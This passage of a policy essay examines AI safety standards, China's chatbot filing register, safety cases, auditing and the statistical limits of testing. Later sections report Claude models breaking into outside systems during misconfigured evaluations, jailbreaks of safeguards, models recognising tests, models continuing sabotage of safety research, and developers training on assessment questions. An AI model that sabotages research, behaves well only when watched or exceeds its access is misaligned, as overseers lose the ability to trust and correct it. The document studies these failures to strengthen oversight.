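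The standards probably differ in grade because they cover different things. A fixed rule suits labels, since a label is either present in the right format or not. Whether an answer harms the national image is a matter of opinion, and the official opinion can change within a week. A recommended standard gives the officials who apply it during a review more room to adapt.

### How many services have filed

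By the end of 2024, 302 services had filed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total a year later at 748, with another 435 applications registered locally. Both totals have since risen faster:

| Period in 2026 | New filings | New local registrations |
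|---|---|---|
| January and February | 48 | 46 |
| March and April | 72 | 49 |
| May and June | 120 | 68 |
| July and August | 124 | 133 |
| September and October | 133 | 224 |

Filings had reached 988 by 30 June, as 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported, and 1,245 by 31 October. Local registrations had reached 955 by 31 October, according to CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The latest filings include three services that run on the phone itself and one that imitates human interaction.

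Each total adds the new entries to the previous total, so it counts every service that has ever completed the procedure, including any that no longer operate. The notices also leave out how many applicants failed, gave up or are still waiting, and Guangzhou's guide sets no time limit for either review. Without figures on these applicants, outsiders cannot tell whether the test is demanding or whether nearly everyone eventually passes.

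### Enforcement

On 30 April 2026 CAC launched a four-month campaign against abuses of AI. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) reports that the first phase targeted companies' failure to file, among other problems. By early July officials had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua.

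The 14,000 products are about nine times the number of services and applications on the two lists at the time. But they also include products with weak content checks, poisoned data or missing labels, and Xinhua gives no separate figure for missing filings. Local registrations are more informative. They roughly doubled between May–June and July–August and rose by another two-thirds in the next two months. Companies don't need a safety report to register, so one worried about the campaign could do it quickly. The growth may also have come partly from an increase in AI applications.

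App stores do some of the enforcement. During the campaign, Huawei added checks for filings and AI labels to its store. In July 2023, a leading app store had already removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked permits to operate in China. For a small developer, removal from an app store may be a more immediate threat than an inspection by the regulator.

### How the standard and the register support each other

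The standard gives every applicant the same list of risks, sample sizes and pass marks, so officials can see what is missing from an application and repeat the tests. Without it, each provincial office would have to decide for itself what a safety assessment should contain, and a report from Shanghai might cover privacy when one from Guangdong did not.

The scores are less comparable because each company writes its own questions. Two services could both score 93 per cent, one on difficult questions and the other on easy ones. The provincial tests may correct for this if officials use a common set of questions and keep it secret.

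China's two-level system also records which filed model each locally registered application calls, information the EU database leaves out. If officials find a serious fault in a model, they can look up the registered applications that depend on it.

Registration also gives the standard more influence. Anyone who wants to launch a public chatbot in China has to deal with GB/T 45654 first, whereas many voluntary standards have few readers and companies can put off adopting them for years. If TC260 finished a good test for dangerous capabilities, CAC could probably add it to the safety assessment without a new law, since Article 17 does not fix the assessment's contents.

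CAC has received a safety report with every filing, including those from applicants who failed at first. It could use these reports to find out which questions nearly every model passes, which requirements companies misunderstand, and whether high scores predict fewer complaints after launch, but it has not published any such analysis. Experience has not yet changed the 5 per cent limit for data sources or the sizes of the question banks, which are the same in the 2025 standard as in the 2024 document. The 2025 standard does give much more detail on how to carry out each check, and it adds requirements for models that run on phones, which CAC now counts separately.

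### The dangers of tying a register to a standard

Developers can treat the minimum score as a target, because a service that scores 91 per cent gets the same kind of filing number as one that scores 99, and improving further gains them nothing at filing. GB/T 45654 suggests that developers use a bank of risky test questions to optimise the model and then test it again. This is sensible if the final test uses new questions, but the standard doesn't require the training questions to differ from those in the assessment. A model that has learned the answers will do better on the test than in actual use. Monthly updates to the question banks reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the developer also writes the updates.

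People may also read the filing number as a safety seal. Operators have to display it, and local governments treat it as a mark of success. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) advertises more than 200 filed models, 30 per cent of the national total. Users can learn from the number which model is behind a product and that somebody is accountable for it, but it is little evidence that the product gives sound medical advice.

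A filing number also becomes less informative as the service changes. The standard requires a company to reassess its model after an important update, but the company does this itself. Article 17 also requires providers to file changes. In September and October 2026, CAC recorded a change to the filing of only one of more than a thousand services. Developers update their models far more often, so most updates evidently do not change the public record.

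The third danger is that a review becomes a licence, because a provider whose application goes unanswered has no filing number and cannot lawfully launch. The filing requirement also affects decisions long before the application. Marcos Sabio, whose firm advises foreign companies on entering the Chinese market, writes in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that filing can shape a product's model architecture, hosting, data flows and launch schedule.

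Officials who can block a launch have leverage over developers, and supporters of the MONITOR Act want American officials to have it too. CAC now completes more than two filings a day, so the review has not stopped the market from growing, although some applicants may wait a long time. The stronger objection is that officials use much of this leverage to police speech. A small company needs official approval of how its harmless chatbot discusses Chinese history, while a developer can run a model capable of serious cyberattacks internally without filing anything.

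## What standards can contribute to a case for safety

China's filing test gives officials a score for how a chatbot answers set questions. A safety case also needs other kinds of evidence, especially for a system that can spend money or change records, and standards can supply only some of that evidence.

### A safety case for a refund agent

An online shop wants an AI agent to deal with its customers. The agent runs on a language model rented from a developer. It can read a customer's messages and orders, and it can issue refunds of up to £200 without human approval. Its mistakes could deny customers refunds they are owed, let fraudsters steal from the shop, or reveal somebody's address.

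The top claim is that the agent is acceptably safe for handling refund requests from this shop's customers. Four smaller claims support it:

1. The agent rarely refuses a valid request. The shop tolerates a rate of up to 1 per cent, because customers can ask a person to look again. Its evidence is a test on 1,000 past requests that staff had judged valid, of which the agent refused four.
2. An attacker who tricks the agent cannot do much damage. The payment software sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and it stops after £5,000 in a day. The agent can open only the orders of the customer who has logged in. Engineers tested these limits by sending forbidden requests straight to the software.
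3. Staff notice and correct the mistakes that remain. The shop logs every decision, checks 200 of them a week, and has held a drill in which staff switched the agent off within ten minutes.
4. The first three claims stay true when the agent changes. The developer must warn the shop before it updates the model, and the shop repeats its tests before accepting the update.

The evidence for the first claim is statistical. With four wrong refusals in 1,000, the shop can be more than 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. With six it cannot, although the observed rate of 0.6 per cent is also below the limit. Even the better result means little if future requests differ from past ones. They may differ, because people might write to a machine differently from how they wrote to staff.

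The second claim is the easiest to defend. The limits are in ordinary software, so they would hold even if the model did everything an attacker asked.

### Which parts a standard can fill

| Part of the case | What a standard can supply | What the shop must find out about its own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Valid requests refused | Definitions of error rates; a test procedure, such as ISO/IEC TS 4213 for sorting items into classes | The test result; whether the test requests resemble future ones |
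| Damage by attackers | Baseline security requirements, such as EN 304 223 | Whether the payment and data limits hold; how the agent responds to attacks |
| Mistakes noticed and corrected | What to log; who handles an incident, and in what order | How many mistakes staff miss; how quickly they stop the agent |
| Changes to the agent | A procedure for approving and recording changes | Test results for each new version |
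| Outside review of all four | Rules on auditors' training and competence | Whether the auditor examined this agent, and what the auditor found |

Shared terms can prevent a serious misunderstanding. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 paper that takes its definitions from ISO, uses "risk mitigation" for measures that make harm less likely or less severe. It avoids ISO's broader term, "risk treatment", because treatment can also mean transferring or accepting a risk. For example, a shop that reports having "treated" the risk of fraud may only have bought insurance.

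ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, is the relevant document for record-keeping. It was still a draft when *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reviewed the work behind the EU's AI Act. The paper also lists a draft on the competence of AI auditors. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the European drafts as a system of interdependent documents, so the shop might not be able to use one of them alone.

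A shared standard also makes one case for safety easier to compare with another, as China's filing test does. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) points out that without a shared standard, every provider would have to devise its own proof.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also belongs in the case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as evidence of an audited process, not of a safe system, but it can still make other evidence more believable. For example, the fourth claim relies on the shop's word that it repeats its tests after every update. Outsiders have a better reason to accept the claim if an auditor has seen the test records.

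The shop can't use any standard in the table to determine whether 1 per cent is a reasonable limit, or whether the four claims are enough. The claims don't cover an agent that misinforms customers about their legal rights, for example. The shop might find this hazard in a standard list, but somebody who knows the shop still has to decide which hazards matter there.

### From a published standard to fewer injuries

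Filling in part of a safety case is one benefit. Supporters of standards usually claim a larger one, that firms which follow a standard become safer. It takes four steps to get there:

1. The requirements reduce risk when a firm follows them.
2. Firms do follow them, and don't just write documents that say so.
3. Auditors catch the firms that fall short.
4. The requirements fit the system in question.

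Most of the evidence on the first step comes from workplace safety. That field has management-system standards similar in form to ISO/IEC 42001 and, unlike AI, decades of injury records. One of them, OHSAS 18001, required firms to have safety procedures but set no limit on injuries. It became the basis for ISO 45001, now widely used.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data for individual workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. This selection effect would exist even if certification changed nothing.

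To measure improvement separately, they matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about equally likely to seek a certificate, then compared how injuries changed in each group. If, for example, injuries fell from ten a year to seven at a certified factory and from ten to nine at its match, they would attribute two of the three avoided injuries to certification. They estimated that certification cut injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent.

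A buyer choosing between suppliers benefits whether safer firms are more likely to be certified or certification makes firms safer, because the certified supplier is safer on average in either case. A government that wants fewer injuries should care only about whether certification makes firms safer, since certifying firms that were already safe does not prevent injuries.

Matching cannot remove every difference between firms. A new manager who cares about safety might seek a certificate and also repair the machines, and the researchers would credit the certificate with both. So it helps to have results from other places:

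- Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to ...*, compared 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 similar uncertified ones. Injuries that cost working time fell by 28 per cent relative to the uncertified firms, but injuries that cost no working time did not.
- Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, followed 1,680 firms in a newer Ontario programme, which pays firms a rebate for completing safety plans. Lost-time injuries showed no clear overall change. Without COVID-19 cases, they fell by about 10 per cent relative to similar firms outside the programme.
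- Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified American manufacturers. Safety improved after certification, and improved more in firms with complex, tightly linked operations.

In the American figures, cases with transfers or restricted duties also fell, which is evidence against the idea that certified firms just move injured workers to light duties to avoid missed days.

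The evidence is less clear on where certification works. Macpherson and McLeod found an effect in construction but none in other sectors, and they warn that unmeasured selection may explain part of it. In the newer programme, manufacturers improved most and construction firms showed no clear change. Small firms gained little or nothing from certification in Ontario, and the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* reports the same for employers of ten people or fewer in Alberta. This is discouraging for AI because a firm of three people can release an agent.

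Certification probably reduces injuries in some firms by between a tenth and a quarter, but no published study has measured whether following an AI standard reduces harm, and there has hardly been time for one. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for language-model applications, calls the evidence on adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. Researchers also lack an AI equivalent of the injury records. Refund agents might be a good place to start measuring, since shops could compare the number of successful appeals before and after adopting a standard.

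The workplace results may carry over to some AI systems better than to others. Employers have long known how to prevent falls and crushed hands, and a management system mainly gets them to do it consistently. Engineers likewise already know how to cap the refund agent's payments and check samples. Nobody yet has a dependable remedy for a model that deceives its testers, so even a firm with excellent procedures would have fewer dependable measures to apply.

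### Whether firms carry out the requirements

Companies can put an AI management standard into practice, at least if they already follow similar standards. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a logistics firm, applied ISO/IEC 42001 to an assistant built on language models. The firm first mapped the standard's requirements to its existing management systems, especially the one for information security. It monitors the assistant with metrics and regularly interviews employees about it. This is the firm's account of its own work, and it does not compare the assistant's errors with and without the standard.

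*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reports pilots and interviews in which participants described AI governance as internal, improvised and specific to each use. Some organisations had no standards for their AI systems. The paper's conclusion that its own proposed framework is necessary deserves a little less weight, but its description of current practice is plausible.

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 European organisations that were preparing for the AI Act's standards, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Providers expected to spend about 100,000 euros a year on compliance staff, along with 10 to 20 per cent of managers' time. A medical technology company put certification alone at more than 200,000 euros. Most interviewees thought complying with a single standard would take about 12 months. Few of the smaller firms helped write the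 standards, and some smaller firms called the discussions one-sided.

These were forecasts, because the interviews took place before the first harmonised standard was finished and before legislators postponed the high-risk duties. Kilian also runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and Ebel works there. Still, a firm with fewer than 20 employees would find such sums hard to afford, and the easiest way to save money is to write the documents and skip some of the work. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, which draws on 15 interviews and a workshop, also finds significant hurdles to implementing the AI Act.

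The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, cites a study that found AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Certification is supposed to be more reliable because an outsider checks a company's work.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Whether a third-party auditor reports accurately depends partly on who pays them. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

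Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when the work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

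The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers assigned about half of them at random to a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers, not the plant, chose the auditor, at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- A second team went back, unannounced, and repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more.

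Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the reform were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were also more truthful at the reformed plants, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

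Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall. An honest report put them at the greatest risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

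This conflict of interest exists in AI. An AI company typically chooses and pays the body that certifies it, and decides whether an outside evaluator may see its models. Experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025) said people judge evaluators mostly by reputation and impressions of their work. A company could therefore look for a lenient auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did, and its customers would struggle to notice.

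AI audits are also less settled than pollution audits. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems made of several components, found that most of the audits had no independent external auditor. More than half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be. This is partly because over 66 per cent of the audits were proposals that nobody had carried out, so the review is better evidence about research than about commercial certification.

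A government could easily copy random assignment and central payment, but repeating the measurements would be harder. In Gujarat, both teams used the same technology and standard procedures, so a large difference between their readings pointed to a bad report. But two competent teams that attack the same AI agent may get different results even if both report honestly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the results of such red-teaming can depend on the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model.

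Test-method standards can therefore also help others check auditors' work. If a standard fixes the procedure for counting wrong refusals, another team can repeat the shop's test on the same 1,000 requests and expose an auditor who invented the result. The team can also send the forbidden requests to the payment software again. Where auditors must rely on judgement, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. It also recommends an oversight body that could inspect auditors, fine them and withdraw their credentials. The Gujarat result supports that proposal, since the old system already had formal penalties but no routine way to find out who deserved them.

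### Whether the requirements fit

A standard can work well for one purpose and do little for another. ISO 9001, a quality-management standard, aims at consistent products, not safe workplaces. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors grew faster. Their injury rates fell only slightly, and their total injury costs did not fall. The contrast with OHSAS 18001, a workplace-safety standard, suggests that a management standard should target the harm it is meant to reduce, although the studies of the two standards used different firms and periods.

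A well-aimed standard can also miss a new hazard. Ontario launched its newer safety programme in November 2019, with no topics on pandemics. When researchers included COVID-19 cases, firms that joined in the first months had no fewer lost-time injuries than similar firms, although their other injuries fell. The organisers added pandemic topics during 2020. An AI standard is likely to need such revisions more often, since a shop could take only an afternoon to give its agent a new ability, such as changing delivery addresses.

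Standards fit AI least well in testing. Companies told Kilian and colleagues that the European requirements lacked clear verification protocols, or set ways to confirm that a system meets them. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but did not know which methods of validating its performance would be acceptable. Firms were especially unsure how to test for bias and robustness. In the refund agent example, such a firm could fill in the rows on logging and changes but would have to guess at the first row.

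The safety frameworks written by developers of the largest models have a similar problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they do not fully align with international risk-management standards and typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike the approaches used in aviation and nuclear power. There are no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks, and no established pre-release check on a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

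The shop can accept that last gap because customers can appeal if its 1 per cent limit is too generous, and staff can count the appeals and tighten the limit the next month. A developer deciding how much help with a biological weapon is tolerable cannot wait for complaints to correct its limit.

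## What conformity with a standard cannot show

Waiting for complaints can fail even with a product far simpler than an AI model. From 2001 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which had a certified quality system, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. It sold hundreds of thousands of them before the French authorities discovered the switch in 2010.

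### Process audits and the PIP implants

PIP appointed its own auditor, the German notified body TÜV Rheinland, as Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) explains. TÜV Rheinland audited the quality management system and the product's design, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Neither check was likely to expose the fraud, because the design on file specified medical silicone and a company can keep orderly records while hiding its use of a different gel. TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008 and never ordered tests on finished implants.

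A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland after PIP went bankrupt. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that, under the law of the time, a notified body had no general duty to inspect without warning, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. It had to do more only when evidence suggested that a device might not comply, and an auditor who never examines a device is unlikely to come across such evidence.

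*EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the case heavily influenced the revision of EU device law. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test device samples.

A similar gap can occur in AI without fraud. A company might test its full model and then, to save money, serve customers a compressed version that behaves slightly differently. An auditor who checked the company's records against ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 18286 could find them all in order. The auditor might detect the difference by also opening an ordinary customer account, without telling the company, and repeating some of the tests on the live service.

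Process audits and product tests therefore work better together. But testing a chatbot is less conclusive than chemically testing which silicone is in an implant, because the tester sees only a sample of the chatbot's answers.

### What a pass rate proves

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 300 dangerous requests and it answers 15 of them instead of refusing, the most that China's filing standard allows. The observed failure rate is 5 per cent, but another 300 requests of the same kind might have produced 12 failures or 20. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate on such requests is about 3 to 8 per cent.

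With such a small sample, some bad models will pass. A model with a true failure rate of 7 per cent would pass, with 15 or fewer wrong answers, about one time in ten. If its developer could repeat the test with new questions and report only the best result, the model would have a better than even chance of passing within seven attempts.

A perfect score also leaves room for failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* tests in a row without a failure is:

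(1 − *p*)^*n*

Testers usually rule out any rate that would have given them such a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. Solving for *p* gives a simple rule, that the highest rate they cannot rule out is about 3 divided by *n*:

| Tests without a single failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

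The lower rows matter for popular products. If people send a chatbot 10 million dangerous requests a year, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 1,000 dangerous answers. A computer can easily send three million test requests, but a person judging one answer a minute would need about 25 years of full-time work to get through them. An AI grader is faster, but it probably makes mistakes more often than once in a million answers, so it could not establish a rate that low on its own.

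### When the sums do not apply

These calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of real use. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that this assumption can be far from true. In four cybersecurity evaluations, its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

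Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. That is about one in 47,000, so an auditor who read 300 of them at random would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing any. The incidents were also clustered, since the same outside partner had built all four evaluations. An auditor could have run any number of tests in a correctly configured environment without learning what Claude would do in a faulty one.

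The sums also assume that nobody is searching for failures. Suppose one automated attack in 10,000 gets past a chatbot's safeguards. An attacker whose program makes 50,000 attempts has more than a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and can then reuse the wording that worked. The average failure rate is a poor measure of how safe the chatbot is against that attacker.

Developers have made their models' safeguards harder to bypass. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how long its own testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Yet the institute could still bypass every system it tested in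 some way, and needing several hours would deter casual attackers more than criminal groups.

### Layers and monitoring

Engineers usually deal with rare failures by adding safeguards, which also reduces the testing needed. Suppose a model, a filter on its answers and a monitor that can suspend accounts each pass 300 tests without a failure, showing that each fails less than once in 100 times. If they fail independently, fewer than one dangerous request in a million gets past all three, and testers have shown this with 900 tests instead of three million.

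The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the model, filter and monitor fail independently. Strange phrasing that confuses the model may also confuse the filter, particularly if the filter is a similar language model. If the filter misses half of the bad answers that reach it, and the monitor misses half of those the filter lets through, the combined failure rate is 1 in 400. Testers therefore need to try the filter on requests that have already produced bad answers from the model, and these take a long time to collect when the model rarely fails.

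Monitoring after release can cover far more cases than any test beforehand. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. However, Anthropic did not find the fourth incident until August, though it had happened in January. A search like this can stop a failure from recurring, but it cannot protect the people harmed the first time.

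Real-time monitors can block an action before it does harm, but they depend on models leaving readable evidence, such as written reasoning about their next step. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring possible in AISI's tests of unreleased models and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A standard that relied heavily on monitoring would need a test of whether the monitors still work.

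### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because the company had programmed them to detect a test and clean up their exhaust. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it. AISI uses the term "evaluation awareness" for models that recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour as a result.

AI models now commonly recognise that they may be undergoing a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

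A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave exactly as it would elsewhere, so the 96 per cent does not measure deception. But this suspicion makes good results harder to interpret. The model may behave well generally or only when it suspects it is being observed, and its score would be the same in either case. Bad results are more informative, since suspecting a test gives a model little reason to misbehave.

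Testers can try to make their tests more realistic. AISI built a tool on top of Petri, an open-source testing program, to imitate the environments in which companies use models. That should help for a while, although a more capable model may notice smaller flaws in the imitation.

Even when recognition is not a problem, the result can depend on which test is used. In an earlier round, AISI tested models for research sabotage, which means secretly undermining the safety research they are supposed to help with. None of the models sabotaged anything unprompted. AISI also ran "continuation" tests, which check whether a model carries on with sabotage that is already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

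Mythos Preview would have received a perfect score under a standard that included only the test for unprompted sabotage. A committee that standardised the continuation test would have to decide how to interpret the model's 7 per cent result, given that the model has not been seen to start sabotage by itself. AISI says its techniques are still in development, and no standards body has agreed a test that can show the absence of deception.

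### The missing upper limit on dangerous abilities

Abilities are easier to test than intentions, but showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability has also become difficult. A tester can show that a model has an ability by watching it succeed at a task. To show that it lacks one, the tester needs tasks hard enough for the model to fail, and has to be sure that the model performed as well as it could.

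METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into the first problem with Claude Mythos 5 in June (METR, 2026). It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish the limit. It still judged the model probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, which a standard test would not supply.

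METR's later reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessment show how much depends on judgement. In August, the company published a long report on the dangers from its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

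If AI models are safe mostly because they are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the case for their safety gets weaker with each more capable model, even if the developer's procedures remain just as good.

METR had much more access to Anthropic's data for its November review, which covered the risk from AI that automates AI research. In that *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by mid-July. When the evaluator and the developer can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold needs to be defined more precisely before a standard can use it as a pass mark.

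### Standardising the report before the test

While the tests are immature, a committee can still usefully standardise how developers report their evidence and lay out their argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows roughly what this could look like. Its section on misalignment has eight numbered claims, much like those in a safety case. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Claim 7 is that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. The section also lists limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

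With numbered claims, a reviewer can say which one fails and how much of the conclusion depends on it. If several developers used the same structure, outsiders could also see that one company had tested for covert abilities and another had only asserted that there were none. A reporting standard could require each developer to state:

- The exact version of the model, and which safeguards were switched on.
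- How many tests the developer ran, how many failed, and how it chose them.
- How long attackers searched for failures, and with what tools.
- How often the model showed signs of suspecting a test.
- What outside reviewers could see, and whether the developer could veto or edit their findings.

METR already publishes information of the last kind. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions. For the November review, METR secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. Readers can use these details to judge how independent each review was.

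A developer can fill in every heading of a report with weak evidence and make a system look safe on paper. A reporting standard would make weak evidence easier to spot, provided that someone qualified reads the reports and has the authority to object. Issuing certificates for completing a report would be a mistake.

### Test standards and the pace of AI

The usual measure of how quickly AI agents improve is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the agent is expected to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months.

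EN 18286 took about 11.5 months to get from public enquiry to citation. At METR's rate, the horizon would grow over that period by a factor of:

2^(11.5 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 9

If the best agents could handle one-hour tasks when the committee published its draft, their successors could handle nine-hour tasks by the time the standard took legal effect. Committees had spent years on the draft before the enquiry opened.

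The factor of nine refers to task length and does not imply a ninefold difference in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

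The doubling time appears fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), it changes by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, although the individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of more than two. A 10 per cent error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put growth over those 11.5 months between 7-fold and 12-fold.

A bigger doubt is whether tidy test tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one observed inside OpenAI and 41 times the one observed inside Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. If Naam is right, committees have more time than METR's figure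 suggests, at least for messy office work. This is less reassuring for cyberattacks, because an attacker can choose tasks that suit the model and try again after a failure.

How much speed matters also depends on the standard. EN 18286 is about procedures, and a duty to assign responsibility or report incidents will make as much sense for an agent that can do nine-hour tasks as for one that can do one-hour tasks. A test standard goes out of date much faster. If a committee had made METR's 38 hard tasks the official test of dangerous ability, Mythos 5 would have made the test useless before most committees could organise a vote.

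One remedy is to divide the document into a main text and an annex. The main text would set a stable goal, for example that an agent must stay within its permissions on tasks as long as those its operator will give it. The annex would list the current tasks and attack methods, and a small expert group would revise it every few months. The group could keep some old tasks in each edition so results from different years remain comparable, and keep some tasks secret so developers could not train on them.

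Frequently revising an annex inside a standard would be awkward in the EU, where the Commission cites a dated version of the standard. A new annex would need its own assessment and citation before it had legal effect. A code of practice is easier to update, but it gives developers less legal protection and so less reason to follow it. Frequent revision also shifts power to the people who write the annex. If outsiders have only two weeks to comment on 40 pages of new tests, a change that happens to suit one large company could easily be adopted.

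### Models with no stated use

Safety assurance concerns a stated use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. The same model may draft birthday messages, where a 1 per cent error rate is a nuisance, and calculate drug doses, where that rate could kill people. Any single acceptable error rate that a committee set for the model would be too strict for the messages or too lax for the doses.

The car industry has dealt with a milder version of this problem. A chipmaker may not know which car its chip will go into, so ISO 26262 allows it to state its assumptions about the car and design for those. The carmaker then has to check that the assumptions are true. An AI developer could likewise publish the uses it has tested, the error rates it found and the safeguards it expects the customer to add. A hospital would then know that the developer had not tested the model on drug doses, and would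 have to test it itself or choose another product.

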